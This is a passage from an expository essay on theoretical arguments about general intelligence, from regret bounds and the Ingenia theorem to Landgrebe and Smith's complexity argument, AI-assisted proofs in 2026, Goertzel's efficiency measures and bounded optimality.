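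These theorems support the idea that most of what an agent has to learn can be shared across goals. A robot that knows its chances at each doorstep can use them to clean, to patrol or to return to its charger. The proof by Richens and colleagues requires competence at only n suitably chosen goals, and the resulting model is in principle enough to plan for any well-defined goal in the same environment. Planning still takes computation for each goal. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and are a perfect model of the game, but a player who knows them still has to work out good moves.

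### Worlds that an agent cannot learn

The same theorem also limits generality, because an agent can't satisfy the regret bound for long goals in a world it can't model. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a broadly capable agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. Where learning such a model isn't feasible, nothing guarantees success at long tasks, and the agent has to learn as it acts, at the speed the world responds.

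A finite memory makes this limit stricter. A complete table for the test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, but no table could cover all the images from a 100-pixel camera. A finite agent can model such an environment only if short rules govern how the pixels change, for instance if most pixels don't affect each other. The view that a finite agent can be general therefore depends on the world having this kind of structure, which a theorem about agents can't guarantee.

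Rare events are a problem even in a simple world. If the robot falls down the stairs once in every 1,000 passes, then with the same n and δ the formula allows an error of about 0.003, three times the probability of a fall. A robot could count as general by this standard without learning that the stairs are dangerous. Whether that matters depends on how much weight its owner gives to avoiding falls.

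### Who decides which goals count

*The Relativity of AGI* makes such choices explicit in a formal definition. An agent is general only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution that weights the tasks, a measure of performance and a budget.

Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on each of 99 tasks and 5% of the time on the hundredth. Its average is about 94% if all tasks count equally and 50% if the hundredth task has half the weight. If the weights are unknown, the average is only guaranteed to be at least 5%, the agent's score on its worst task. Scores also depend on the computation budget, since a chess program that plays well with a minute per move may play badly with a hundredth of a second.

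*The Relativity of AGI* also makes the stronger claim that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can destroy generality, but the proof doesn't support this in general, because it requires a shift larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows an agent to fail at 10% of tasks by weight, and the agent currently fails at 4%. It remains general until more than six percentage points of weight move to tasks at which it fails, so its generality is relative to the distribution but can withstand small changes in it.

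Setting the weights by simplicity would poorly reflect what people value. A tax code is long and full of arbitrary exceptions, yet many people would rather have help with their taxes than with simple number puzzles. In practice, developers set the weights when they choose training data and tests. A company that weights languages by their number of speakers will call a translation system general even if it fails at hundreds of languages with few speakers, though those speakers could reasonably disagree.

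Simplicity depends on the reference machine. Ebtekar and colleagues address this by agreeing on a small common machine and making interpreters for all other known languages available at the vantage point. A program in any of these languages then needs only a few extra bits, so the choice of language hardly matters. Simplicity still depends on which information the builders make available to the system. Different things are simple for a system with access to a medical library than for one with access to a law library. For prediction, giving both systems both libraries can reduce this difference, but a finite system then needs time to search them.

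### Goals outside the favoured set

Some goals that people care about have no pattern to exploit. Nobody can work out a stranger's phone number from general principles, so an agent has to store it or look it up. Storing such facts often takes little memory. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits, and a million of them fit into about four megabytes. A finite agent can therefore add many arbitrary facts to a general method, as long as each fact is small.

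Opponents are harder to handle, because they can seek out the cases where a bias fails. The sequence that defeats the ideal generalist is uncomputable, so nobody will produce it on purpose. But by Legg's argument, a rival can easily exploit any predictor that a computer can run. A burglar with a copy of the robot's program could simulate it and always choose the unguarded door. The robot can protect itself by choosing between two doors at random, which stops the burglar half the time, even if the burglar knows its program. A specialist built for a burglar who always uses the back door would do better until the burglar changed doors.

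## The view that even human-level intelligence is out of reach for computers

LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, even though he thinks no system can be good at everything. Some researchers deny that machines can reach even human breadth. One group argues that learning to behave like a human would take more computation than anyone will ever have. Another argues that nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a mind, so there would be no model for a computer to run. Either argument would limit machines much more than a trade-off among goals does, since human brains reach this breadth with finite resources.

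### Learning to behave like a human

The argument from computation comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a human must exist, but they deny that engineers can find one by machine learning. Their fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has perfect data about what people do in different situations and may use any existing or future learning method.

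Van Rooij and colleagues call the engineer's problem *AI-by-Learning*. Dr. Ingenia receives a number K and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours. The task is to find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation drawn from D, written as a string of n bits.
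- A(s) is what the algorithm does in that situation.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a human might show in situation s. An algorithm that picks behaviours at random succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|.
- ε(n) is the required advantage over chance, and δ(n) is the required probability that the learning method finds such an algorithm at all. Both may be tiny, as long as each stays above 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large.

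This is a very weak requirement. Suppose a situation takes 100 bits to describe and there are four possible behaviours, only one of which is human, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n², the algorithm has to succeed only 25.01% of the time, and the learning method may fail in 9,999 attempts out of 10,000.

The proof uses an artificial problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*, which has no special connection with people. A solver receives samples of n-bit questions with yes-or-no answers, a number k, and a promise that one of these cases holds:

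1. Some efficient program of at most k bits answers every question correctly.
2. No program of at most k bits is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the margin in case 2 is 1/2^100, far too small to notice. The solver has to say which case holds, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no method solves such problems in *polynomial time*, which is a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A cipher gives some idea of the difficulty. If the answers come from a strong cipher, a short program that contains the secret key predicts all of them, but they look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.

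Now suppose that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the questions as situations and "yes" and "no" as the only behaviours, set K = k, and let M learn from the samples.
2. Test the program that M produces on new samples and count its correct answers.
3. Repeat these steps many times and keep the best program.
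4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "case 1". Otherwise answer "case 2".

In case 1 a good program exists, so M must find one that beats chance in at least some of its attempts. In case 2 no such program exists. Distinguishing a success rate of 50.01% from 50% takes a few hundred million samples, but the number of samples grows only as a power of n. The whole procedure therefore runs in polynomial time, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

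Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human until someone tests it rigorously. They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language and perception, because these also have to cope with an unlimited range of situations. Building a mind piece by piece would not help either, because if engineers could make and join the pieces quickly, they would have a quick method for the whole.

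The theorem is more relevant to finite computation than the no-free-lunch theorems are, because the problem it concerns is hard only when time is limited. With unlimited time, Dr. Ingenia could run every program of up to K bits on the samples and keep the one that fits best, and the number of samples needed would grow only in proportion to K. It is less clear whether the problem is about human beings.

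### What the proof assumes about people

The description of AI-by-Learning takes D to be the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof requires M to work for every distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time, including the output of a cipher. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that these are different requirements. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on ciphers. It could not then be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof would not reach its contradiction.

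Since the proof uses no facts about people, one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, and prove in the same way that no method can learn those labels. But a neural network learned them in 2012. To show that ImageNet is not an exception, Guerzhoy adds the trivial task of deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same proof would imply that no method can learn this either.

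Van Rooij and colleagues did prove that no fast method can learn every rule that a fast program can compute. Computer scientists already knew this, and Guerzhoy traces it to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. He compares the step from this result to human behaviour with assuming that a particular logical formula is hard to solve because SAT is NP-hard. SAT is the problem of finding values of true and false that make a formula true. It is NP-hard in general, but formulas in which each condition involves at most two variables are easy to solve, so one has to examine a particular formula to show that it is hard.

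Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that the theorem gives a lower limit on the real difficulty, because real engineers lack Dr. Ingenia's perfect data. But while they made Dr. Ingenia's task easier in some respects, they also made it harder in another, because the method must handle distributions that no human would produce. Guerzhoy finds one possible defence in the paper and in a post by van Rooij, which is that D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. This condition is far too weak, because it still allows distributions full of ungrammatical sentences and illegal chess moves.

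A better repair would be to find something in human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a cipher. People can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that the written steps would make learning easier if the data included them. If the data left out both the steps and the secret key, a machine couldn't predict the result. That failure would be uninteresting, because another human couldn't predict it either, and a machine with its own key could encrypt messages just as people do.

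Any proof that computers can't learn human behaviour would also have to account for learning methods whose built-in biases happen to suit that behaviour. Children show that such biases exist, because they learn to speak and act like the people around them within a few years. The Ingenia theorem doesn't imply that engineers can't find a similar bias, though they may never find one.

Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their conclusion. In a 2026 article for psychologists (listed as a reference in Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*), they again treat AI systems as decoys. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), a paper on Guerzhoy's website, sorts sceptical arguments by the limit they appeal to, such as uncomputability, intractability or unlearnability. It uses the Ingenia theorem to show how stating an argument precisely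 can reveal its flaws.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that computers cannot reach human-level intelligence, however much computing time they have. They first made the argument in a 2022 book and defend it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. If nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, more computing power won't reproduce its behaviour. They hold that a human being in a natural and social environment is a system of this kind. They use the term *complex system* for one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings, never settles into equilibrium and has no stable set of possible states.

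The formal part of their argument concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble described by Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 90% of the original money, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while a typical player has about 50 cents.

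In machine learning, a model that makes few errors on its training data is guaranteed to make few errors later, provided that the later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition. For example, new contexts and intentions keep arising in a conversation, so no sample of past conversations is adequate.

The argument has a gap, because a method can work without a guarantee. Non-ergodicity by itself doesn't prevent modelling either. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet one line of arithmetic describes it completely. Landgrebe and Smith respond that such a simple example doesn't generalize to real complex systems. If so, something other than non-ergodicity must make minds impossible to model. People also have to cope with a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith regard the brain as entirely physical and define intelligence as its ability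 to respond adequately to such changes without preparation. They don't identify anything that lets a brain do this and that a machine couldn't have.

Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they reply to two theoretical arguments for AGI. The first is that neural networks are *universal approximators*, meaning that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. They point out that this shows only that a suitable network exists. Training may never find it, and the theorem assumes a fixed function and a fixed range of inputs.

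The other argument relies on a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good reason not to expect an exact copy of a brain, but AI researchers have mostly not tried to make one.

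### Whether imperfect models are enough

Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist at Smith's university, criticizes the book on this point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* The paper argues that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect model when an imperfect one might do. Self-driving cars, for example, only need to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. They don't need to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. People also have to act on incomplete models of the world, because anyone who tried to take in every detail would be too overwhelmed to act.

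Rapaport distinguishes *simulation*, which produces the same results as the original by any method, from *emulation*, which also copies the original's method. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can emulate the brain, but general intelligence may only require simulation. Human abilities also vary, so a machine would only have to get within the human range, not match any particular person.

Rapaport also points out that by "cannot", Landgrebe and Smith may mean either that no known mathematics can model a complex system or that no mathematics ever could. Their conclusion depends on the stronger claim, but Rapaport finds evidence only for the weaker one. Turing showed that a program that solved the halting problem would lead to a contradiction, which proved that no such program exists. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. To rule out a future revolution in mathematics, they cite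 the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

Landgrebe and Smith give a partial answer in their 2026 paper. They accept that language models are useful partial models, for example of mostly correct grammar, but argue that intelligence needs the whole system. Mental illness and intoxication can do great harm by disturbing only some of the brain's processes. This shows that human brains depend on all their parts, but a machine built differently might not need the same parts, just as aircraft don't need feathers to fly.

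Landgrebe and Smith also reject high test scores as evidence of general intelligence. They cite an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. Several leading models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad tests don't prove that machines lack ability, but they predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training data.

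### Hard problems with easy cases

The Ingenia theorem is a *worst-case* result, meaning it limits how well any method can do on the hardest examples. Typical examples can be much easier. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer Gwern, mentions the sorting method Quicksort. Programmers use Quicksort even though it may need up to 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items that start in an unlucky order. It typically needs fewer than 30 million.

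Mathematics is a good test of whether worst-case limits matter in practice, because the limits are proven and the answers can be checked. Dean and Naibo (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that these limits do matter. They treat the search for proofs as a single problem with infinitely many cases, which is to decide whether a given statement follows from the axioms of mathematics. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement.

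Even much simpler parts of mathematics can be intractable. Presburger arithmetic covers the addition of whole numbers but not multiplication. A program can determine whether any statement in it is true, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in the 1970s that some short statements have only impractically long proofs. Dean and Naibo concluded that AI will not bring "a substantial reduction in the difficulty" of finding proofs.

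They examined three open questions that computers had helped to settle. One was whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. In 2016 a team led by Marijn Heule showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Their SAT solver used about four years of processor time and produced a 200-terabyte proof.

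Dean and Naibo classify this as brute force, because the program had no information about the mathematical meaning of the question. But it also shows that an instance of SAT, an NP-hard problem, can be far easier to solve in practice than the worst case. The final formula had 3,745 variables, which allow about 10^1,127 combinations of values, and the solver ruled out all of them without trying each one.

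Dean and Naibo found that the questions computers had settled each amounted to a logically simple claim, that some number has a property a program can easily check. If such a claim is true, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually confirm it. Most famous conjectures claim that *every* number has some property, or have an even more complicated form, and no list of examples can confirm them. In a later post for mathematicians, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, Dean and Naibo wrote that they knew of no significant open question of this kind that automated methods had resolved.

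They did not rule it out. A program can check a proof, so a search through all possible proofs will eventually find one if it exists. They also recognized that the questions mathematicians ask might be easier than arbitrary ones, and considered this objection important.

### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The conjecture implies that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. No single arrangement of points could refute it, because it concerns growth as n increases. In *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) obtained disproofs from a public model without web access. The model produced a correct or essentially correct disproof in each of eight trials, using about 107,000 tokens of reasoning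 on average.

In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Again, searching through examples would not have been enough, because the conjecture sets a limit for all waves of a certain type. In November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, and Andreas Maier wrote an article about it that month. Multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices therefore takes about n^2.25 operations, and no method can do much better.

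The matrix result has both logical forms that Dean and Naibo distinguish. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it repeatedly to larger matrices gives an exponent of about 2.81. A computer could find such a method by trial and error, and a few lines of algebra would confirm it. The lower limit of 9/4 rules out every method of this kind with a smaller exponent, for matrices of every size, and no number of failed attempts to find one could prove that.

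In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Dean and Naibo had listed as a significant open question. Their observation about what automated methods had achieved is therefore out of date, as is their forecast that AI would not make proofs much easier to find.

Brute force doesn't explain these results well. Even if the model had chosen between only two options for each of the 107,000 tokens in one of Huang's trials, there would have been 2^107,000 possible texts, so it must have been very selective. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, an earlier system, does search through many possible steps, but a trained network suggests which ones to try. When that fails, the system practises on variants of the problem, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Dean and Naibo use "brute force" only for searches that ignore the mathematical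 content of a question, but AlphaProof's search adapts to that content.

None of these proofs contradicts a worst-case theorem. Church and Turing showed that no program can decide every statement, so a program that settled every famous conjecture would still be unable to decide some others. The proofs do count against the argument's assumption that the difficulty of the general problem is a good guide to how hard people's questions are. However, a list of successes doesn't give a success rate. Mathematicians also tend to work on questions they expect to be able to answer, so the proofs are little evidence of how AI would do on statements chosen in some other way.

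Some problems remain hard because people designed them to be. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes a situation in which AI provides most of the benefits of a fast method for every NP problem, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. Worst-case limits matter most when an opponent chooses the problem. Cryptographers choose cases as close as possible to the worst, whereas schedules, routes and many theorems have structure that a program can use.

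The proofs are only indirect evidence about the Ingenia theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a machine can prove theorems without thinking like a human, but this would narrow their claim. AI-by-Learning requires imitating human behaviour, and a machine that achieves many goals in a non-human way would fail at that but could still be generally intelligent.

The evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction is more direct. GPT-5.5 Pro came out nearly a month before OpenAI published its disproof, so the model could not have learned the answer from that publication. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics follows explicit rules, unlike a conversation or a crowded street. Success in mathematics still shows that a machine can go well beyond the examples in its training data, though it doesn't settle whether machines can handle those situations.

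### Complexity and practical advantage

Gwern's essay addresses a related argument, that complexity will prevent AI from gaining much advantage over people even if it becomes more intelligent. The writer Ramez Naam has argued that most interesting problems become disproportionately harder as they grow. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N², an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70% of its own level. If the effort grows exponentially, the returns are even smaller.

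The arithmetic is correct, but Gwern argues that the conclusion depends on several doubtful assumptions, including that an agent needs a perfect answer. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. An agent can also use methods that are usually fast or usually right, or change the problem. For example, warehouse robots with poor vision can follow markings on the floor.

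Complexity classes also leave out constant factors. Two agents may face the same exponential growth while one runs a thousand times as fast, has better software or uses far more computers. Naam assumes fixed resources, but an intelligent agent can often obtain more. A small advantage can also have large effects. Generalized chess takes exponential time to play perfectly, yet a computer that plays ordinary chess only somewhat better than its human opponent will win most of their games. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out, in a passage Gwern quotes, that machines would not have to solve every hard problem to overtake people, because human methods are imperfect too.

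These arguments show only that complexity theory doesn't rule out a large advantage for AI, not that AI will gain one. Gwern's list of ways around hard problems also includes giving up generality, which is a trade-off among goals. A method that sorts only whole numbers from a limited range needs about n steps to sort n items, while one that sorts any items that can be compared needs about n · log n. For a million items, the first method is faster by a factor of about 20.

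## The view that limited resources are part of what intelligence is

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks that intelligence is a way of coping with too little knowledge and too little time, so finite computation is part of what intelligence is rather than an obstacle to it. On this view, an agent with unlimited resources would not need intelligence. Other researchers accept part of this view but keep the usual idea of an agent that achieves goals, and judge the agent by how well it uses the machine it has. If they are right, doing worse at some goals to do better at others doesn't make an agent less intelligent, provided that it makes the trade well.

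### Wang's assumption

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it can run that procedure. A program that sorts a list has both, so Wang doesn't consider it intelligent.

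Wang turns the assumption into three requirements. The system must be *finite*, with roughly constant speed and memory that it manages itself, unlike an ordinary computer, whose user has to decide what to delete when the disk is full. It must also work in *real time*, because new tasks can arrive at any moment and a solution loses value the longer it takes. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds gives its user nothing after two seconds and nothing extra after seven. The system must also be *open* to tasks and information with any content, as long as it can read their form. It has to cope with facts that contradict its beliefs and with jobs it has never learned to do. The disk and algorithm examples come from *A General Theory of Intelligence*, a book on Wang's website.

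According to Pennachin and Goertzel, an earlier version also required the system to make guesses that might prove wrong and to reorganize its memory on the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean the attempt to adapt, whatever its result. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner learns that the cat sleeps under the sofa every morning, so it starts in the kitchen. If the cat moves to the kitchen, the new routine wastes time, but the robot has still adapted, because Wang judges the change by the robot's past experience. The opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or a computer's sorting program. Intelligence has the advantage only in worlds between two extremes, because a fixed ability is simpler and more efficient when the world hardly changes, and neither works when the world is chaotic.

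One consequence is that a problem stops requiring intelligence as soon as programmers find an algorithm that solves it with the available computing resources. Wang agrees with the outsiders who reason this way, though AI researchers often complain that they give the field no credit for its successes.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a commentary on Wang's article, argues that success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when people judge animals and human experts. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that adaptation in Wang's sense does not guarantee success. A robot that keeps adapting but never gets the floor clean would still meet the definition, which is hard to accept. Wang regards intelligence as a matter of degree but gives no formula for measuring it, so the definition can't be used to tell which of two adaptive robots is more intelligent.

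### Is AIXI intelligent?

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, fails Wang's test because it has infinite computing power. Wang adds that people don't usually call an agent intelligent for examining every possibility and picking the best, which is basically what AIXI does. Pennachin and Goertzel observe that AIXItl, although finite, fails too, because it only emulates intelligence through a very wasteful search. They found AIXI's failure unintuitive, since they took AIXI to solve any problem at least as well as any finite system.

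Legg and Hutter argue that including resource limits in a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent has them, and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person, and nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

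Wang replies that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that giving a limited system more resources doesn't necessarily make it behave like an unlimited one. Wang also notes that every intelligence test has a time limit. This is weaker support than it seems, because a time limit rewards speed regardless of the size of the brain or computer. The rat example is good evidence that people judge intelligence by what an agent can do rather than by the resources it uses.

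Unlimited computation also removes only one of the two insufficiencies in Wang's definition, that of resources. AIXI still starts out ignorant of its environment and has to adapt by learning from experience, but it never has to choose what to think about. Wang also seems mistaken in objecting that AIXI's actions can change its rewards but not its environment, since in Legg and Hutter's framework the environment's response can depend on everything the agent has done.

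This is partly a dispute about the word "intelligence", but it affects research. If Wang is right, studying an ideal agent with unlimited resources is a poor way to learn how to build a limited one. Genewein and colleagues still treat AIXI as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but acknowledge a significant gap between the theory and today's practice.

### Dividing intelligence by its cost

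Pennachin and Goertzel define intelligence without reference to resources and use a separate term, "efficient intelligence", to account for them. Legg and Hutter nearly agree, since they say a key goal of AI is to find algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation.

Legg and Hutter point out that their own measure already rewards another kind of efficiency, learning quickly from little data. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes this the core of intelligence, which it defines as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing to new cases. An agent can use data efficiently but waste computation, or vice versa. AIXI, for example, needs little experience but unlimited computation.

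Goertzel turned efficient intelligence into a formula, first in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) and again in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*. The starting point is *pragmatic general intelligence*:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T)

- π is the agent, μ an environment, g a goal and T a period of time. The sum runs over all combinations of μ, g and T.
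- ν(μ) is the weight of the environment, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment.
- τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of that length, and 0 otherwise. A minute is too short to judge whether a robot keeps a flat clean.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect during the period.

The formula resembles Legg and Hutter's, but it separates goals from environments and allows any weights, not only those based on simplicity. Goertzel wanted a measure that suits people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialized.

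*Efficient pragmatic general intelligence* divides each reward by Q, the amount of resources the agent uses to earn it. Q combines time, memory and energy in a single number. Because an agent may use different amounts on different occasions, the formula also includes η(Q), the probability that it uses Q units:

Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · η(Q) · V(π, μ, g, T) / Q

Goertzel's third measure, *intellectual breadth*, describes how evenly an agent's ability is spread across contexts, where a context is a combination of environment, goal and period. Each context's share, p, is the agent's weighted reward per unit of resources in that context, divided by the sum of this quantity over all contexts. Breadth is the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ p · log₂ p.

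Suppose two robots do two jobs, cleaning and guarding, and both jobs have a weight of one half:

| Robot | Cleaning | Guarding | Pragmatic | Efficient | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 for 9 units | 0.9 for 9 units | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit |
| Quick | 0.8 for 2 units | 0.2 for 2 units | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.72 bits |

The thorough robot has the higher pragmatic intelligence, but the quick robot ranks higher once we account for the computation each one uses. The quick robot scores 0.4 per unit of computation at cleaning and 0.1 at guarding, so cleaning makes up 80% of its total and guarding 20%. Because these shares are unequal, its breadth is below 1 bit, the maximum for two jobs.

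Breadth does not depend on how good the agent is. A robot that scored 0.01 at both jobs with the same resources would be as broad as the thorough one. Because the measure uses reward per unit of resources, breadth also falls when one job needs more resources than the other. If the thorough robot could clean with 1 unit but still needed 9 to guard, its breadth would fall to 0.47 bits, even though it would be just as good at both jobs.

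Dividing by resource use can also favour agents that do hardly anything. Suppose a third robot only drives in a straight line, scoring 0.05 at each job and using 0.01 units. Its efficient intelligence would be 5, 20 times that of the quick robot. Goertzel mentions an alternative: treat low resource use as a separate objective and look for agents that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. But all three robots could pass that test, since each one that scores higher also uses more resources.

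To choose among the robots, the owner can subtract points for each unit of resources used. At 0.05 points per unit, the thorough robot scores slightly higher than the quick one, 0.45 to 0.40. At 0.1 points per unit, the quick robot wins, 0.3 to 0. The owner can also choose based on a fixed limit, and if 9 units are available for each job, the owner should take the thorough robot, however inefficient it is.

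### Settling for a good enough answer

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, had studied agents with limited time long before this. He argued that real people and firms can't find the best option and instead *satisfice*, which means they search only until they find an option that meets a preset "aspiration level".

Suppose the robot needs a route to its charger. Checking a route takes 1 second, and driving it takes anywhere from 10 to 30 seconds, with all times equally likely. If the robot takes the first route it checks, it needs 21 seconds on average. If it keeps checking until it finds a route of 16.3 seconds or less, it checks about three routes and needs 16.3 seconds on average, including the checks. An aspiration level of 16.3 seconds is best because, once the robot has found a 16.3-second route, one more check would save on average only the 1 second it takes.

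Wang acknowledges Simon's influence but considers "insufficient" resources a stricter condition than "bounded" resources, because an agent with bounded resources could accept only the tasks it can handle, whereas Wang's agent must be open to any task.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian grant that satisficing describes many real decision makers, but object that it doesn't specify what designers should build. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but they left the rest of the agent's design fixed.

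### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian looked for a standard that a real agent could meet. They compared four:

- A *perfectly rational* agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Choosing takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.
- A *calculatively rational* agent eventually arrives at what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.
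- An agent with *metalevel rationality* finds the best combination of computation and action for each decision. Finding that combination is often harder than the original decision.
- A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the best program for its machine.

They define the program of a bounded-optimal agent as:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

- M is the machine, and L_M is the set of all programs it can run.
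- E is a set of possible environments, each with a probability.
- V(l, M, E) is the average utility that results from running program l on machine M in those environments.

The other three standards apply to actions or computations, and there may be no program that produces the ones they require in time. Bounded optimality applies to programs, which are what designers control. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so slow computation lowers V without a separate time penalty.

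Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer that plays tournament chess against grandmasters and has 8 megabytes of memory for its program. That is 2^26 bits, or about 67 million, so the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits. Most of these programs don't play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected result. A program that follows every line of play to the end of the game is not the best, because it would lose on time.

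Limited resources can also change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Unlimited reasoners who play a known number of rounds always betray. They betray in the last round because nothing follows it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman that mostly cooperative play is stable if each player's number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. For instance, a player with fewer states than rounds can't count to the last one. This supports Wang's claim that limited agents aren't just worse copies of unlimited ones.

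### The cost of deciding what to think about

An agent that carefully chooses what to think about spends time choosing. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximize its expected utility after allowing for the resources that deliberation uses. But the agent also has to deliberate to work out how much deliberation is worthwhile.

Suppose the robot often meets blocked doorways, half of them simple and half difficult. Its quick planner takes 2 seconds at a simple doorway and 10 at a difficult one, an average of 6. Its careful planner always takes 5. A robot that first inspects the doorway can use the quick planner for simple ones and the careful planner for the rest, which takes 3.5 seconds on average plus the inspection. Inspecting saves time if it takes less than 1.5 seconds. But the robot would also need time to do this calculation, and more time to decide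 whether to do it.

Bounded optimality stops this regress because the designer compares complete programs by their results. Time spent deciding how to think counts like any other computing time, so it needs no special rule. If inspecting takes 1 second, a program that always inspects needs 4.5 seconds on average, and one that always uses the careful planner needs 5. A program that first spends a second deciding whether to inspect, and then does, needs 5.5. The best of these programs therefore inspects every doorway without first deciding whether to.

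### Sorting mail
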